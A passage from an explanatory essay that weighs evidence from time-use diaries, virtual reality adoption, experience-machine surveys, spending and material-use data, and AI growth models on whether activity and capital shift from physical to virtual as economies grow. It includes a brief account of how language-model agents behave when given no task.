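They used time diaries, leaving out members of the military and full-time students aged 24 and under, to estimate what they call leisure Engel curves. An ordinary Engel curve shows how spending on a product changes with income. A leisure Engel curve shows how time on an activity changes with total leisure. In simplified form, the relation is

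ln h = a + β ln H,

where h is time on one activity, H is total leisure, and β is the percentage by which h rises when H rises by 1%. If β is above 1, the activity takes a growing share as leisure increases, and the economists call it a leisure luxury. For young men, recreational computing is distinctly one.

Suppose a man has 60 hours of leisure a week and spends four of them on games, with β equal to 2. If his leisure grows by 5%, to 63 hours, the curve predicts about 10% more gaming, or 4.4 hours. If he plays for six hours instead, the method attributes the extra 1.6 hours to better technology. The next step is to work out how much the improvement raised the value of an extra hour of leisure, and so how much less he would choose to work at the same wage.

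β reflects how quickly people tire of an activity. If a second hour of gaming is nearly as enjoyable as the first, a better game can lead people to play for many more hours, including some they would have spent working. Improving an activity that people tire of quickly would add less time.

In a 2017 working paper, Aguiar and colleagues calculated that better games and recreational computing explained about half of the increase in young men's leisure. They predicted that these improvements would reduce young men's paid hours by 1.5% to 3%, or 36 to 72 minutes in a 40-hour week. That was 38% to 79% of the gap between the fall in young men's hours and the smaller fall in older men's. The published article still concluded that the technology had reduced young men's labour supply.

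The economist Gray Kimbrough disputed this reading in the working paper *Xboxes and Ex-workers?*. Attributing all of the unexplained gaming to technology is a weak point, because gaming may also have become more socially acceptable for adults, or more of a man's friends may have started to play. Either change would show up in the calculation as an improvement in games. The estimate also depends on a curve that stays the same over time. If unemployed men use their free time differently from men on holiday, a fall in the number of jobs could change the amount of gaming in a way the curve doesn't capture.

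In 2025, people without a job had about two and a half hours more leisure a day than employed people. They spent roughly 64% of the extra time on television and only 9% on games and computers. This group includes many retired people, so the figures don't refute a claim about men in their twenties, but they do suggest that many people are not strongly drawn to games. Even for young men, the upper estimate is that games reduced paid hours by 3%.

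### Virtual reality

Immersive virtual reality is another test, since a headset replaces almost all of the user's view of the physical world. If people were only waiting for more convincing simulations, headsets should have spread quickly once they became affordable.

Virtual and augmented reality headsets have sold in the millions, but there is little evidence that most owners use them regularly. The market researcher IDC estimated that companies shipped 8.8 million in 2022, about a fifth fewer than the year before. In a 2023 survey of American teenagers by the investment bank Piper Sandler, 29% owned a virtual reality device, but only 4% of those owners used it daily and 14% weekly.

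Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021 to signal a commitment to shared virtual worlds. According to Meta's annual results, Reality Labs, its headset and smart glasses division, had operating losses of about $77 billion from 2021 to 2025, while the division's revenue stayed at around $2 billion a year. In January 2026, Meta cut jobs in the division and moved investment from virtual reality towards smart glasses, which people wear while going about in the physical world.

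The failure of headsets counts against the idea that people will move into any simulation that looks sufficiently real. But it is better evidence about present equipment than about simulations in general or what people ultimately want. Headsets are heavy, make some users sick, and prevent the wearer from eating or supervising a child. Flat-screen games avoid most of these problems and have done much better. A comfortable headset might well change the result.

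### Would people choose a perfect simulation?

Philosophers have asked whether people would choose simulated experience if hardware were not a limit. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank and believed that everything was real. He thought people would decline to plug in for life and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

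In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Weijers (2014) reported that 84% of the students he asked about a version of Nozick's original case chose reality. This seems to support Nozick, but refusing the machine also means keeping one's present life. The students' answers could therefore reflect status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an existing arrangement because it already exists.

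De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had been connected to such a machine by mistake and that their whole life so far had been a simulation. They could stay or return to reality. In one version, their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 87% chose to stay in the machine. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46% stayed. When their real life was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half stayed.

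Attachment to the life they knew explains the students' choices better than an overwhelming concern for living in reality or a concern only for the quality of their experiences. Most would have left in all three versions if reality mattered that much to them, and far more people would have accepted Nozick's offer if they cared only about their experiences. The Monaco result is especially hard to explain on either view, because half the students turned down a life that was real and apparently very comfortable. Their attachment needn't be a mere bias, since somebody might stay because the people they love are in the simulation.

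Weijers then tried a scenario with no obvious status quo. A stranger has spent half of his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches, and has had his more enjoyable experiences in the machine. Participants split almost evenly on which life he should choose from now on. This removes much of the case for a strong general preference for reality, but it doesn't establish a strong preference for simulation. The participants were also students answering a hypothetical question about a stranger, so they had nothing at stake.

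All these cases assume that the tank keeps working. Somebody has to supply its electricity and feed the body inside, so even if everyone chose the machine, we would learn what people prefer but not how many physical resources they would use.

### What staying at home did to energy use

Americans have been spending more time at home since 2003, and Taylor, Morris and Speroni, in *America is becoming a nation of homebodies*, found that the pandemic accelerated this trend. Because screens are one reason people stay in, energy researchers have used the same time-use diaries to study whether people use less energy when they spend more time indoors.

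*Changes in Time Use and Their Effect on Energy Consumption in the United States* (Sekar, Williams and Chen, 2018) compared how Americans spent their time in 2003 and 2012. In 2012, the average American spent almost eight more days a year at home, about a week less in other buildings such as offices and shops, and about a day less travelling. Homes used more energy as a result, but the estimated savings from travel and other buildings were larger. The net reduction was about 1,700 trillion British thermal units in 2012, or 1.8% of national energy use.

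The shift indoors apparently reduced the physical footprint. The saving came mostly from what people stopped doing. An evening with a video game saves energy if it replaces a 30-kilometre drive, but uses more if it replaces an evening with a book. The calculation would also count extra time at home spent cooking or sleeping, so it doesn't isolate the effect of virtual activity.

The size of the saving depends on whether buildings use less energy when fewer people are in them. If an office has a tenth fewer people in it but keeps all its floors heated, most of the expected saving disappears until the owner closes part of the building. People who save money on petrol may also spend it on something else that uses energy. The study period ended in 2012, before the recent rapid growth in data centres for AI. The result is good evidence that virtual time can replace more energy-intensive habits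 among people, whose days have a fixed length.

### From people to AI systems

People have only 24 hours in a day, so an extra hour of games takes an hour from something else. An AI system can add computers and run more copies of itself, so it can simulate far more without doing any less physical work. This difference is the main reason to hesitate before applying findings about human time use to AI.

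People also need time to look after their bodies. Sleep and other personal care took 9.8 hours of the average American's day in 2025, or 11 hours including meals. People can't give much of that time even to very good games. An AI system also needs upkeep, such as electricity, cooling and repairs, but it can delegate the work or do it in parallel, so upkeep uses its resources more than it limits its time.

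Human values are an even weaker guide to what AI systems would value. Games appeal to people because designers build them around rewards that evolution made attractive, such as achievement, status and company. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that artificial rewards of this kind could divert whole civilisations. An AI system gets its goals from training, and one trained to design bridges may not find a virtual bridge satisfying. It may not value experiences at all, in which case Nozick's experience machine would offer it nothing.

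The diaries are also a poor test of the inward shift, which is a claim about growing intelligence, because what changed between 2003 and 2025 was mainly technology. A comparison by education comes slightly closer to testing it. Among Americans aged 25 and over, those with an advanced degree spent about 54% of their leisure on television, games and computers in 2025, compared with 69% for those who had finished high school but not attended college. A simple version of the claim would predict the opposite, although education is a poor measure of intelligence and the groups also differ in income and working hours.

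One part of the human evidence may apply to AI systems. In the study of young men, better technology increased the hours they spent on virtual activity because the value of an additional hour fell slowly. Better simulations would have the same effect on any system that valued simulated activity for its own sake and got nearly as much from the millionth hour as from the first. But the study doesn't show whether an AI system would have that kind of goal.

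### AI agents with nothing to do

A few researchers have directly studied what AI systems do when given no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), the computer scientist Stefan Szeider studied agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Each agent ran in repeated cycles in which it reasoned, acted, and wrote feedback to itself, and a persistent memory carried its notes from one cycle to the next.

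In 18 runs with six models, Szeider found three patterns of behaviour. Some agents organised projects and worked through them systematically. Others planned investigations of their own thinking, much as a researcher would, and a third group developed philosophical ideas about their own nature. Some models followed the same pattern every time. Szeider also had models assess these behaviours in themselves and in others. The assessments differed from model to model, which is a reason not to treat an agent's account of itself as a measurement.

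Anthropic had seen a related tendency in conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 that could talk about anything. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reports that in 90% to 100% of these conversations, the models soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. Many of the conversations drifted into expressions of gratitude and spiritual language.

The agents' writing about their own nature isn't simulated activity in the sense used here, because it needn't model a world. The agents also had no robot, workshop or money, so they couldn't have chosen physical activity over computation. Their behaviour therefore doesn't show which they would have preferred.

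An agent without a task is still influenced by its training and its prompt. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines reflecting on their existence, and developers then train them further to behave in particular ways. Telling an agent that it is free to do anything may itself suggest the role of a machine discovering its freedom. Some models behave consistently across runs, which fits this explanation because each run starts from the same training.

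A more informative experiment would give agents a budget to spend on computing, robot time or laboratory work. Researchers could then change the prices and the agents' goals separately. If agents with very different goals all moved their spending towards simulation, and moved more of it as they became more capable, that would be direct evidence for an inward shift. If the split simply followed the goals and prices, people's leisure screen time would be a poor guide to how AI systems will divide their resources.

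## Does spending move from physical to virtual goods as economies grow?

Time diaries count an hour of a free video game and an hour of skiing equally, although the skiing usually costs far more. Records of spending and production provide a different test of the shift from physical to virtual activity, because they cover the whole economy, including the physical output that continues alongside virtual activity. Virtual goods here are things people use in digital form, such as games, streamed films and software.

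### How a lower price affects quantity and spending

When something becomes cheaper, people usually buy more of it, but their total spending on it can go up or down. For example, Fouquet and Pearson (2006), in *Seven Centuries of Energy Services*, estimated that by 2000 light in the United Kingdom cost less than a three-thousandth of its price in 1800, and that the average person used about 6,500 times as much. Spending on light per person therefore at most roughly doubled. Income per person rose about fifteenfold, so the share spent on light fell sharply.

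The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers replace one thing with another when relative prices change. If virtual goods become 1% cheaper relative to physical goods and people buy 2% more of them relative to physical goods, σ is 2. When σ is above 1, purchases grow faster than the price falls, so the virtual share of spending rises. When σ is below 1, people buy more virtual goods but spend a smaller share of their money on them.

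For a buyer who would split spending evenly at equal prices, the virtual share of spending is

p_v^(1−σ) / (p_v^(1−σ) + p_p^(1−σ)),

where p_v is the price of virtual goods and p_p is the price of physical goods.

Suppose a household spends $100 on physical goods and $100 on virtual goods, and every item costs $1. The price of virtual goods then falls to one cent, while physical goods still cost $1 and the household's budget stays the same.

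| | Before | After, σ = 0.5 | After, σ = 1 | After, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual share of spending | 50% | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| Virtual goods bought | 100 | 1,818 | 10,000 | 19,802 |
| Physical goods bought | 100 | 182 | 100 | 2 |

With σ at 0.5, 0.01^(1−0.5) is 0.1, so the virtual share of spending is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. The household spends $18 on virtual goods and gets 18 times as many as before. It moves the $82 it saves to physical goods and gets almost twice as many of those. Virtual goods make up 91% of the items it buys.

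With σ at 2, the household nearly stops buying physical goods, but the number it buys still depends on its income. If its income later grew fiftyfold at the new prices, it would again buy about 100.

The value of σ depends on how well one good can replace another. An e-book can replace a paperback, so σ is probably high for books. A navigation app can't replace a car and is most useful to someone who has one, so σ is probably low for navigation apps and cars.

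### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained why spending can move towards things that don't get cheaper. A string quartet still takes four musicians half an hour to play, as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now makes far more in an hour. Concert halls have to raise musicians' pay to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If audiences don't cut back much, concerts take a growing share of spending even though musicians have become no more productive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

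Similarly, as manufactured goods became cheaper relative to services such as teaching and nursing, services as a whole took a larger share of spending. *Baumol's Climate Disease* (2023) lists five earlier studies whose estimates of σ between goods and services range from about 0 to 0.5, and uses 0.2 in its own model. If σ between virtual and physical goods were also 0.2, the hundredfold price fall would cut the virtual share of spending from 50% to about 2.5%, while the quantity of virtual goods would grow nearly fivefold.

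Under Baumol's account, the rapidly falling prices of virtual goods would not lead them to take over spending. Virtual goods resemble factory goods, and the growing share of spending would go to things that are hard to make more cheaply, such as land or a nurse's time.

Other estimates of σ are higher. *The Race between Technology and Woman* (2020) compared five-year changes in prices and spending shares across sectors in OECD countries. Because a surge in demand can itself raise prices, it used wages to isolate price changes that came from producers' costs. Its estimates of σ ranged from 1.01 to 1.10, with a margin of error that includes 1. At σ = 1.1, the hundredfold price fall would raise the virtual share only from 50% to 61%.

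Estimates of σ disagree partly because they categorize spending differently. If statisticians count the whole price of a washing machine as spending on goods, they include the work of the lorry driver and the shop assistant. If they count that work separately as services, they get a lower σ. Neither set of estimates is for virtual and physical goods, and we can learn little about σ between games and houses from σ between e-books and paperbacks.

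The formula also assumes that only prices affect how people divide their money. *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) used data on households in the United States and India and national data from 39 countries. It found that rising incomes accounted for most of the movement between agriculture, manufacturing and services within countries. A family that becomes richer spends a smaller share of its income on food even if food prices don't change. If richer people particularly want virtual goods, growth could therefore increase the virtual share even if those goods don't get cheaper. But richer people also tend to spend more on physical things, such as bigger homes and more flights.

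### How large the digital economy is

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) keeps a separate account of the digital economy. *Introducing Consumer Durable Digital Services into the BEA Digital Economy Satellite Account* (Bridgman, Highfill and Samuels, 2023) reports that the digital economy's share of American GDP rose from 7.8% in 2005 to 10.3% in 2021. Adjusted for prices, digital output grew by 6.4% a year and the whole economy by 1.7%.

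Over 16 years, those rates multiply digital output by 2.7 and total output by 1.3. Digital output therefore about doubled relative to the economy, but its share of GDP rose by only a third because the relative price of digital products fell by about 36%. If the lower price were the only reason people bought more of them, σ would be about 1.6. That is probably too high, because higher incomes and new products such as the smartphone also increased purchases.

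The account also covers much more than virtual goods. It includes computer hardware and e-commerce, so when someone orders a sofa online, part of the retailer's margin counts as digital. E-commerce made up almost a quarter of the digital economy in 2021. BEA's *U.S. Digital Economy* (2023) lists software as the largest single activity in 2022, at 24% of the total, followed by telecommunications at 18%. The digital economy came to $2.6 trillion that year, or 10.0% of GDP, according to BEA (2024). That is still the latest official year, as BEA's *Digital Economy* page lists newer research on AI and data but no later edition of the account.

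IAB's *Measuring the Digital Economy* (2025), from an advertising trade body, gives a larger and more recent figure of $4.9 trillion for the American digital economy in 2024, or 18% of GDP. This figure includes companies that run the physical infrastructure for computer networks or manufacture the hardware, as ITIF's *US Digital Economy Output Reached 18 Percent of GDP in 2024* (2026) explains. The difference between 10% and 18% is therefore partly due to definitions and does not reflect two years of growth alone.

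Household spending has moved much less. Byrne and Corrado (2020) studied what Americans pay for internet access, mobile phone service, cable television and streaming. They found that the price of a given volume of service, such as an amount of data or talk time, fell by 12% a year from 1988 to 2018, which is a factor of about 46 over the 30 years. But these services accounted for only a little over 2% of household consumption in 2018. If their share had started at 0.5% and σ had been 2, it would have reached about 19%.

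This makes a high σ for access services unlikely, though that conclusion depends on how one measures the price. Official price indexes for these services rose slightly. A person who downloads 50 times as much data, mostly because videos have become sharper, may not feel 50 times better off.

### Investment in things without a physical form

Companies' investment has moved further away from physical things than households' spending has. *World Intangible Investment Highlights* (2026), by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and Luiss Business School, covers 29 economies that produce 57% of world output. Intangible investment, which includes research, software, brands and ways of organising a company, came to more than $10 trillion in 2025. It made up 12.8% of those economies' GDP, against 11.8% for tangible investment such as buildings and machinery. WIPO's director general,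 Daren Tang, said in its announcement that "global economic value is shifting from physical assets to intangible assets".

He is right about shares. But tangible investment also grew between 2008 and 2025, by 0.98% a year after inflation, compared with 3.5% for intangibles. At those rates, companies and governments invested about 18% more in buildings and machines in 2025 than in 2008, and about 80% more in intangibles.

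Intangible doesn't mean virtual either. Software and databases made up around 18% of intangible investment in 2023, compared with over 30% for organisational capital, such as a retailer's system for running its shops, and about 21% for research and development. Much of the non-software investment helps companies make or sell physical products. For example, a better battery design is an intangible asset that may lead companies to make many more batteries.

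The shift also varies with how developed a country is. The United States invested 15.6% of GDP in intangibles and 10.3% in tangible assets, while Latvia invested 10.1% in intangibles and 21.5% in tangible assets. In India and the Philippines, tangible investment grew faster than intangible investment over the past decade, as both countries built roads, factories and power stations. WIPO also reports that tangible investment has recently revived in rich countries, largely because AI companies need data centres and electricity.

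### Goods that cost nothing

Spending figures leave out most of the value people get from free digital services. If a search engine charges nothing, national accounts record the value of its use by consumers as zero. GDP can even fall when people become better off. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of WhatsApp, a free messaging service that largely replaced paid text messages. GDP falls when people stop paying for texts, even though they can now send more messages.

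*The Digital Welfare of Nations* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) estimated the missing value by surveying 39,717 Facebook users in 13 countries. The researchers offered each person between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and carried out the offer for some of those who accepted. Of those offered $100, 24% refused. Half of users would have accepted about $31. The researchers also asked people to pick the most and least valuable items from lists that included digital services, sums of money and meeting friends in person. They used these choices to estimate the value of nine other services relative to Facebook.

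"The Digital Welfare of Nations" estimates the total value of ten digital services across 13 countries at $2.52 trillion a year, or about 6% of the countries' combined GDP. On average, users ranked Google Search above meeting friends in person. So virtual goods can matter a lot to people who spend almost nothing on them.

The exact total is less certain. It relies on a sample of Facebook users, and people often demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Four of the eight authors worked for Facebook's parent company, Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research. It would also be a mistake to add the $2.52 trillion to digital spending and compare the sum with spending on physical goods, because physical goods are also worth more to people than their price. Most households, for example, would demand far more than their water bill to go without running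 water for a month.

*GDP-B* suggests that free services have had a modest effect on growth. It estimates that counting Facebook would add 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to the growth of American welfare from 2004 to 2017.

### Using less material

If virtual goods replaced physical ones on a large scale, total use of materials should fall. Andrew McAfee, a researcher at MIT, argued in *More from Less* (2019) that this decline had begun in the United States. He used government data to show that Americans' total use of steel, copper, timber, fertiliser and many other resources had peaked while the economy kept growing. Materials cost money, so competing companies try to use less of them, and computers help. Drinks companies cut the weight of an aluminium can from about 85 grams to about 13. A smartphone replaced a camera, a map, a music player and several other devices.

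Digital replacements of this kind are still a small part of the household budget. Reinsdorf and Schreyer (2017) calculated how much official statistics might overstate inflation by missing the savings when a digital product directly replaces a physical one. Using the average spending pattern in OECD countries, they found an error of only about 0.1 percentage points a year, even with pessimistic assumptions for each product. Cameras and maps were never a large share of household spending, and other goods, such as refrigerators, have no digital replacement.

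Replacing a physical product with a digital one can also save one resource and use more of another. Matt Brennan and Kyle Devine found that the US recorded music industry's use of plastic fell from about 61 million kilograms in 2000 to about 8 million in 2016, as listeners moved from CDs to downloads and streaming. But they estimated that greenhouse gas emissions rose because of the electricity needed to store and send music. Estimates of streaming's energy use vary widely, so the rise in emissions is less certain than the fall in plastic.

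National figures like McAfee's also omit materials inside imported goods. They include copper that arrives as metal, but not the copper in an imported car, so a country can appear to use less material because its factories have moved abroad. *The Material Footprint of Nations* (Wiedmann, Schandl and colleagues, 2015) traced raw materials through trade to the country where people used the final products. Across 186 countries, a 10% higher GDP was associated with a material footprint about 6% higher. On this measure, some of the savings rich countries had reported became smaller, and others disappeared. Imports are unlikely to explain everything McAfee found, since American factories also increased their output for much of the period.

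Global figures aren't distorted when countries move material-intensive production abroad. According to the International Resource Panel's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (2024), annual use of materials rose about three and a half times, from 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to 106 billion. Population growth explains only part of this, because use per person also rose, from 23 to 39 kilograms a day. World output grew roughly fivefold over the same period, so each dollar of output needed perhaps 30% less material, but that saving was too small to offset the growth in output.

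Resource use will probably keep growing, because poorer countries still have much to build. People in rich countries use six times as many resources as people in low-income countries, according to Rural 21's *2024 Global Resource Outlook*. UNEP's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* (2024) projects that resource extraction could rise by 60% between 2020 and 2060 without new policies. It estimates that sweeping changes could reduce that growth by a third, to about 40%.

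Recycling has not kept up either. Resource Media's *Global economy needs ‘fundamental restructuring’ to achieve circularity* reports an estimate that the use of recycled materials rose to 7.3 billion tonnes in 2021, but their share of all materials fell from 7.2% in 2018 to 6.9% because the use of new materials grew faster.

Economists use the term "decoupling" for a weakening of the link between economic output and resource use. Decoupling is relative if resource use grows more slowly than output, and absolute if resource use falls while output grows. *A Systematic Review of the Evidence on Decoupling of GDP, Resource Use and GHG Emissions* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020) examined 835 studies and found that relative decoupling was common for materials and greenhouse gases, but long-lasting absolute decoupling was rare. It concluded that the rates of decoupling seen so far would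 not produce large, rapid cuts in resource use. Some rich countries have reduced their carbon emissions while growing, even after counting emissions from imports. But a fall in emissions does not necessarily mean a fall in resource use, because a country can cut emissions by replacing coal with wind power, which still takes steel, copper and land.

### The rebound effect

Greater efficiency makes things cheaper, and the extra use that follows is the rebound effect. The economist William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when better steam engines were increasing Britain's demand for coal. Its size is

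rebound = 1 − (actual saving / expected saving).

Suppose electricity is the only cost of a service, so halving the electricity it needs also halves its price. If every 1% fall in price increases use by about 0.5%, people use the service 41% more. Electricity use then falls by 29% instead of 50%, so the rebound, the share of the expected saving lost to extra use, is about 41%. If people respond three times as strongly, use grows to 2.8 times its old level and electricity use rises by 41%, which is a rebound of more than 100%.

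Rebound also depends on energy's share of the price. If electricity is only a fifth of the cost, halving the amount needed lowers the price by 10%. Even with the stronger response, use then grows by only 17%, and most of the expected saving remains. Rebound is also smaller when people already have as much as they want. For example, few families heat their homes to 30°C after buying a more efficient boiler.

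*Empirical Estimates of the Direct Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, Dimitropoulos and Sommerville, 2009) concluded that the rebound for household heating, cooling and car travel in rich countries is generally below 30%. That figure leaves out what people do with the money they save and how cheaper energy changes the rest of the economy. *Energy Efficiency and Economy-wide Rebound Effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) included those effects and found that economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. Economy-wide effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe the same economy without the efficiency improvement.

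The household with the $200 budget shows how cheaper virtual goods could increase total energy use. Suppose each dollar spent on physical goods uses 1 kilowatt-hour and each dollar spent on virtual goods uses 0.2, so the household starts at 120 kilowatt-hours. Virtual goods then become 100 times cheaper and need 100 times less energy each. If σ is 2, the household's energy use falls to about 42 kilowatt-hours. If σ is 1, it stays at 120. If σ is 0.5, it rises to about 185 because the household shifts spending to physical goods.

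Companies can respond in a similar way when digital tools make them more productive. *Structural economic change under the digital transformation* (2026) simulated how improvements by digital suppliers spread to other industries. Prices fell and total output rose at every elasticity tested. With a 40% improvement in digital productivity and an elasticity of 1.25 between digital inputs and labour or capital, gross output rose by about 3.4% when other industries relied heavily on digital inputs, while GDP rose by only 0.6% and household welfare by 0.3%. Gross output counts sales between companies as well as final products, so much of the extra activity was within supply chains. The simulation doesn't measure materials, but it illustrates how cheaper computation can expand the rest of an economy.

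### When total physical use would fall

Total material use falls only if material use per unit of output declines faster than output grows. Since 1970, world output has grown by about 3% a year, while material use per unit has fallen by a little over half a percent a year. At that rate of growth, material use per unit would have to fall about five times as fast to hold total use steady. The evidence from human economies therefore supports a shift toward virtual goods in the make-up of output, more clearly in production and investment than in household spending. It supports a fall in total physical use only for particular materials in some rich countries.

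Future economies could shift more of their spending to virtual goods, since the price formula allows a high σ. Physical growth must also end eventually. Vinding (2017), in *The future of growth*, describes a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy showing that if energy use grows by 2.3% a year, solar panels would have to cover all of Earth's land in less than 350 years. Any growth after such a limit would have to come from getting more value out of the same resources. Vinding also cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that this can't continue forever, because after about 3,000 years at today's growth rates, every atom in the galaxy would have to support the equivalent of one person's present standard of living.

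Physical goods could still take most spending even if their supply were limited. Suppose spending again starts evenly split, and virtual output grows a hundredfold while the supply of physical goods stays fixed. If σ is 2, the physical share of spending falls to 9%. If σ is 0.5, competition for the fixed supply raises the price of physical goods until they take 99% of spending.

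## How would an economy run by AI systems divide its capital?

If AI systems did most of an economy's work, people or AI systems would still have to decide how much to invest in computers and how much in mines, factories and houses. No such economy has existed. Today's investment figures are a starting point, although they reflect what people want to buy. Economists have also built several models of what might come next.

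### Data centres and robots today

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, up from about 415 in 2024, and projected 950 for 2030. Its newest outlook projects 1,000 for 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The IEA expects data centres' share of the world's electricity demand to rise from 1.5% in 2025 to about 3% by 2030.

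Investment is growing faster than electricity use. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and should rise another 75% in 2026, which would bring it above $700 billion. According to Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, these companies' combined investment now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production.

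Spending has risen while the price of any given level of AI ability has fallen sharply. Matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge cost $20 per million tokens (about 750,000 words) in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. The IEA reports that electricity use per AI task is also falling quickly, but that more people use AI and energy-intensive uses such as AI agents are spreading. This looks like a very large rebound effect, though part of the extra money buys abilities that weren't available before.

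Robots are a much smaller business. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly production had been doubling.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
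| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, and most buyers of humanoids want them for research or marketing. The robot arms, which are used mainly in electronics and car factories, are probably worth the most in total. Even if each arm cost $100,000 with installation, a year's production of them would cost $57 billion, about a tenth of the $565 billion that Asianet Newsable gives for data-centre investment in 2025.

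This doesn't necessarily mean that capital is moving into simulation, because much of what data centres do, such as handling e-mail or drafting letters, isn't simulation, and robots are a tiny part of physical capital. The 29 economies in WIPO's figures invested over $9 trillion in buildings, machinery and other tangible assets in 2025. Data-centre investment worldwide was equal to about 6% of that sum.

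### Computers in place of workers

In *GATE* (2025), a growth model from the research organisation Epoch AI, an imaginary planner divides the world's output at each moment between consumption and four kinds of investment: computer hardware, research into better hardware, research into better software, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner chooses the division that makes people's consumption over time as valuable as possible, with later consumption counting for less.

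Computing is worth buying in this model because it replaces workers. The more computing the planner spends on training AI, the larger the share of tasks AI can do. The rest of the computing runs "digital workers" on those tasks. Output is

Y = A · T^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ,

where T is the combined labour of people and AI systems, K is ordinary capital, and F is anything nobody can make more of, such as land. The exponents α and μ set how much K and F contribute, and A is the level of technology, which stays constant.

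The tasks that make up T are poor substitutes for one another. A building firm with a thousand architects and no bricklayers can't finish a house. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks in *GATE* is about 0.6. If AI can do half of all tasks in unlimited quantities, and the people who already did the other half keep doing it, total labour grows to only about 2.9 times its original level, because the human tasks limit it. If AI can do 90% of tasks, total labour grows to about 35 times its original level. If displaced workers can move into the remaining tasks, these multiples rise to nearly 6 and about 345.

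These multiples help to explain a result that surprised the model's builders. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) finds that growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti also assume that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, but they expect growth to speed up only slowly over several decades. They call the tasks that hold output back "weak links". They fitted their model to the history of automation in the United States, where machines took over one task after another without causing explosive growth.

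If the unautomated tasks are mostly physical, more digital architects add very little, and the next dollar is better spent on a bricklaying robot. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the model, describes a planner that instead moves capital into computing. Investment in computing may pass 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time, and much of it comes out of conventional capital. The planner invests before AI produces much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so starting to replace their labour sooner is worth a lot.

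Potlogea and Ho estimated that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. The share fell to about 15% when they accounted for uncertainty about how far automation can go and for developers capturing only part of the benefit of their research. Both estimates are far more than the $565 billion that companies invested in data centres. Potlogea and Ho took the gap as some evidence that the world underinvests in AI, but acknowledged that the model might be wrong in ways investors can see.

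One such fault directly affects the physical share. The model assumes that AI can do any job with computing alone, even bricklaying, which would also require a robot body. Epoch AI names this as a cause of unrealistic predictions. The assumption probably makes little difference while AI is taking over office work, but after that the model spends money on computing when it would have to go to robots. The model also treats consumption as a single good, so its planner never chooses between a physical house and a virtual one.

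### When computing can do any kind of work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers a more distant future in which AI can do all valuable work given enough computing, and computing keeps growing. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing; otherwise, its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, delivering goods, and science. Supplementary work, which might include literature or hospitality, can stay at the same level while everything else grows.

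Restrepo proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. Suppose people make all the deliveries and AI does everything else. As computing grows, the factories turn out more and more goods, but the number of deliveries stays the same and goods pile up in warehouses. At some point, moving computing from the factories to the lorries raises output more than making still more goods would. The same thing happens at every bottleneck. Once computing can expand all of them together, output follows

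Y = A(Q + H),

if all work is bottleneck work. Q is the supply of computing, H is the computing it would take to replace the work people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing. A worker is then worth the computing he or she saves. Since H stays fixed while Q grows, the share of income that goes to the owners of computing, Q/(Q + H), approaches 100%.

Much of the activity in such an economy could still be physical. When work requires acting on the physical world, Restrepo lets Q stand for a bundle of computing and energy that controls and powers machines. Suppose designing a house takes one unit of Q, and digging the foundations and laying the bricks takes 99. Then 99% of Q goes to physical work, whether the economy builds ten houses or ten million. "Computing" earns nearly all the income in both cases, but building ten million houses takes a million times as many bricks.

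The same paper has a formula for how much computing should go to research, which includes a lot of simulation as a means:

λ = g / (βr + (1 + β)γg).

Here λ is the research share, g is the growth rate of computing, r is the rate at which society discounts the future, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and γ measures how much people dislike consumption that rises steeply over time. If computing grows by 20% a year, r is 3% and γ is 1, the best research share is 47% when β is 1 and 22% when β is 3, with the rest of the computing used for production. Output then grows at g(1 + 1/β), which is 40% or 27% a year, faster than if all the computing went to either use. A fast-growing economy could therefore devote a great deal of its computing to simulated activity in order to increase its physical output. Some of the research budget would also have to go to automated laboratories.

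### Virtual offices in crowded cities

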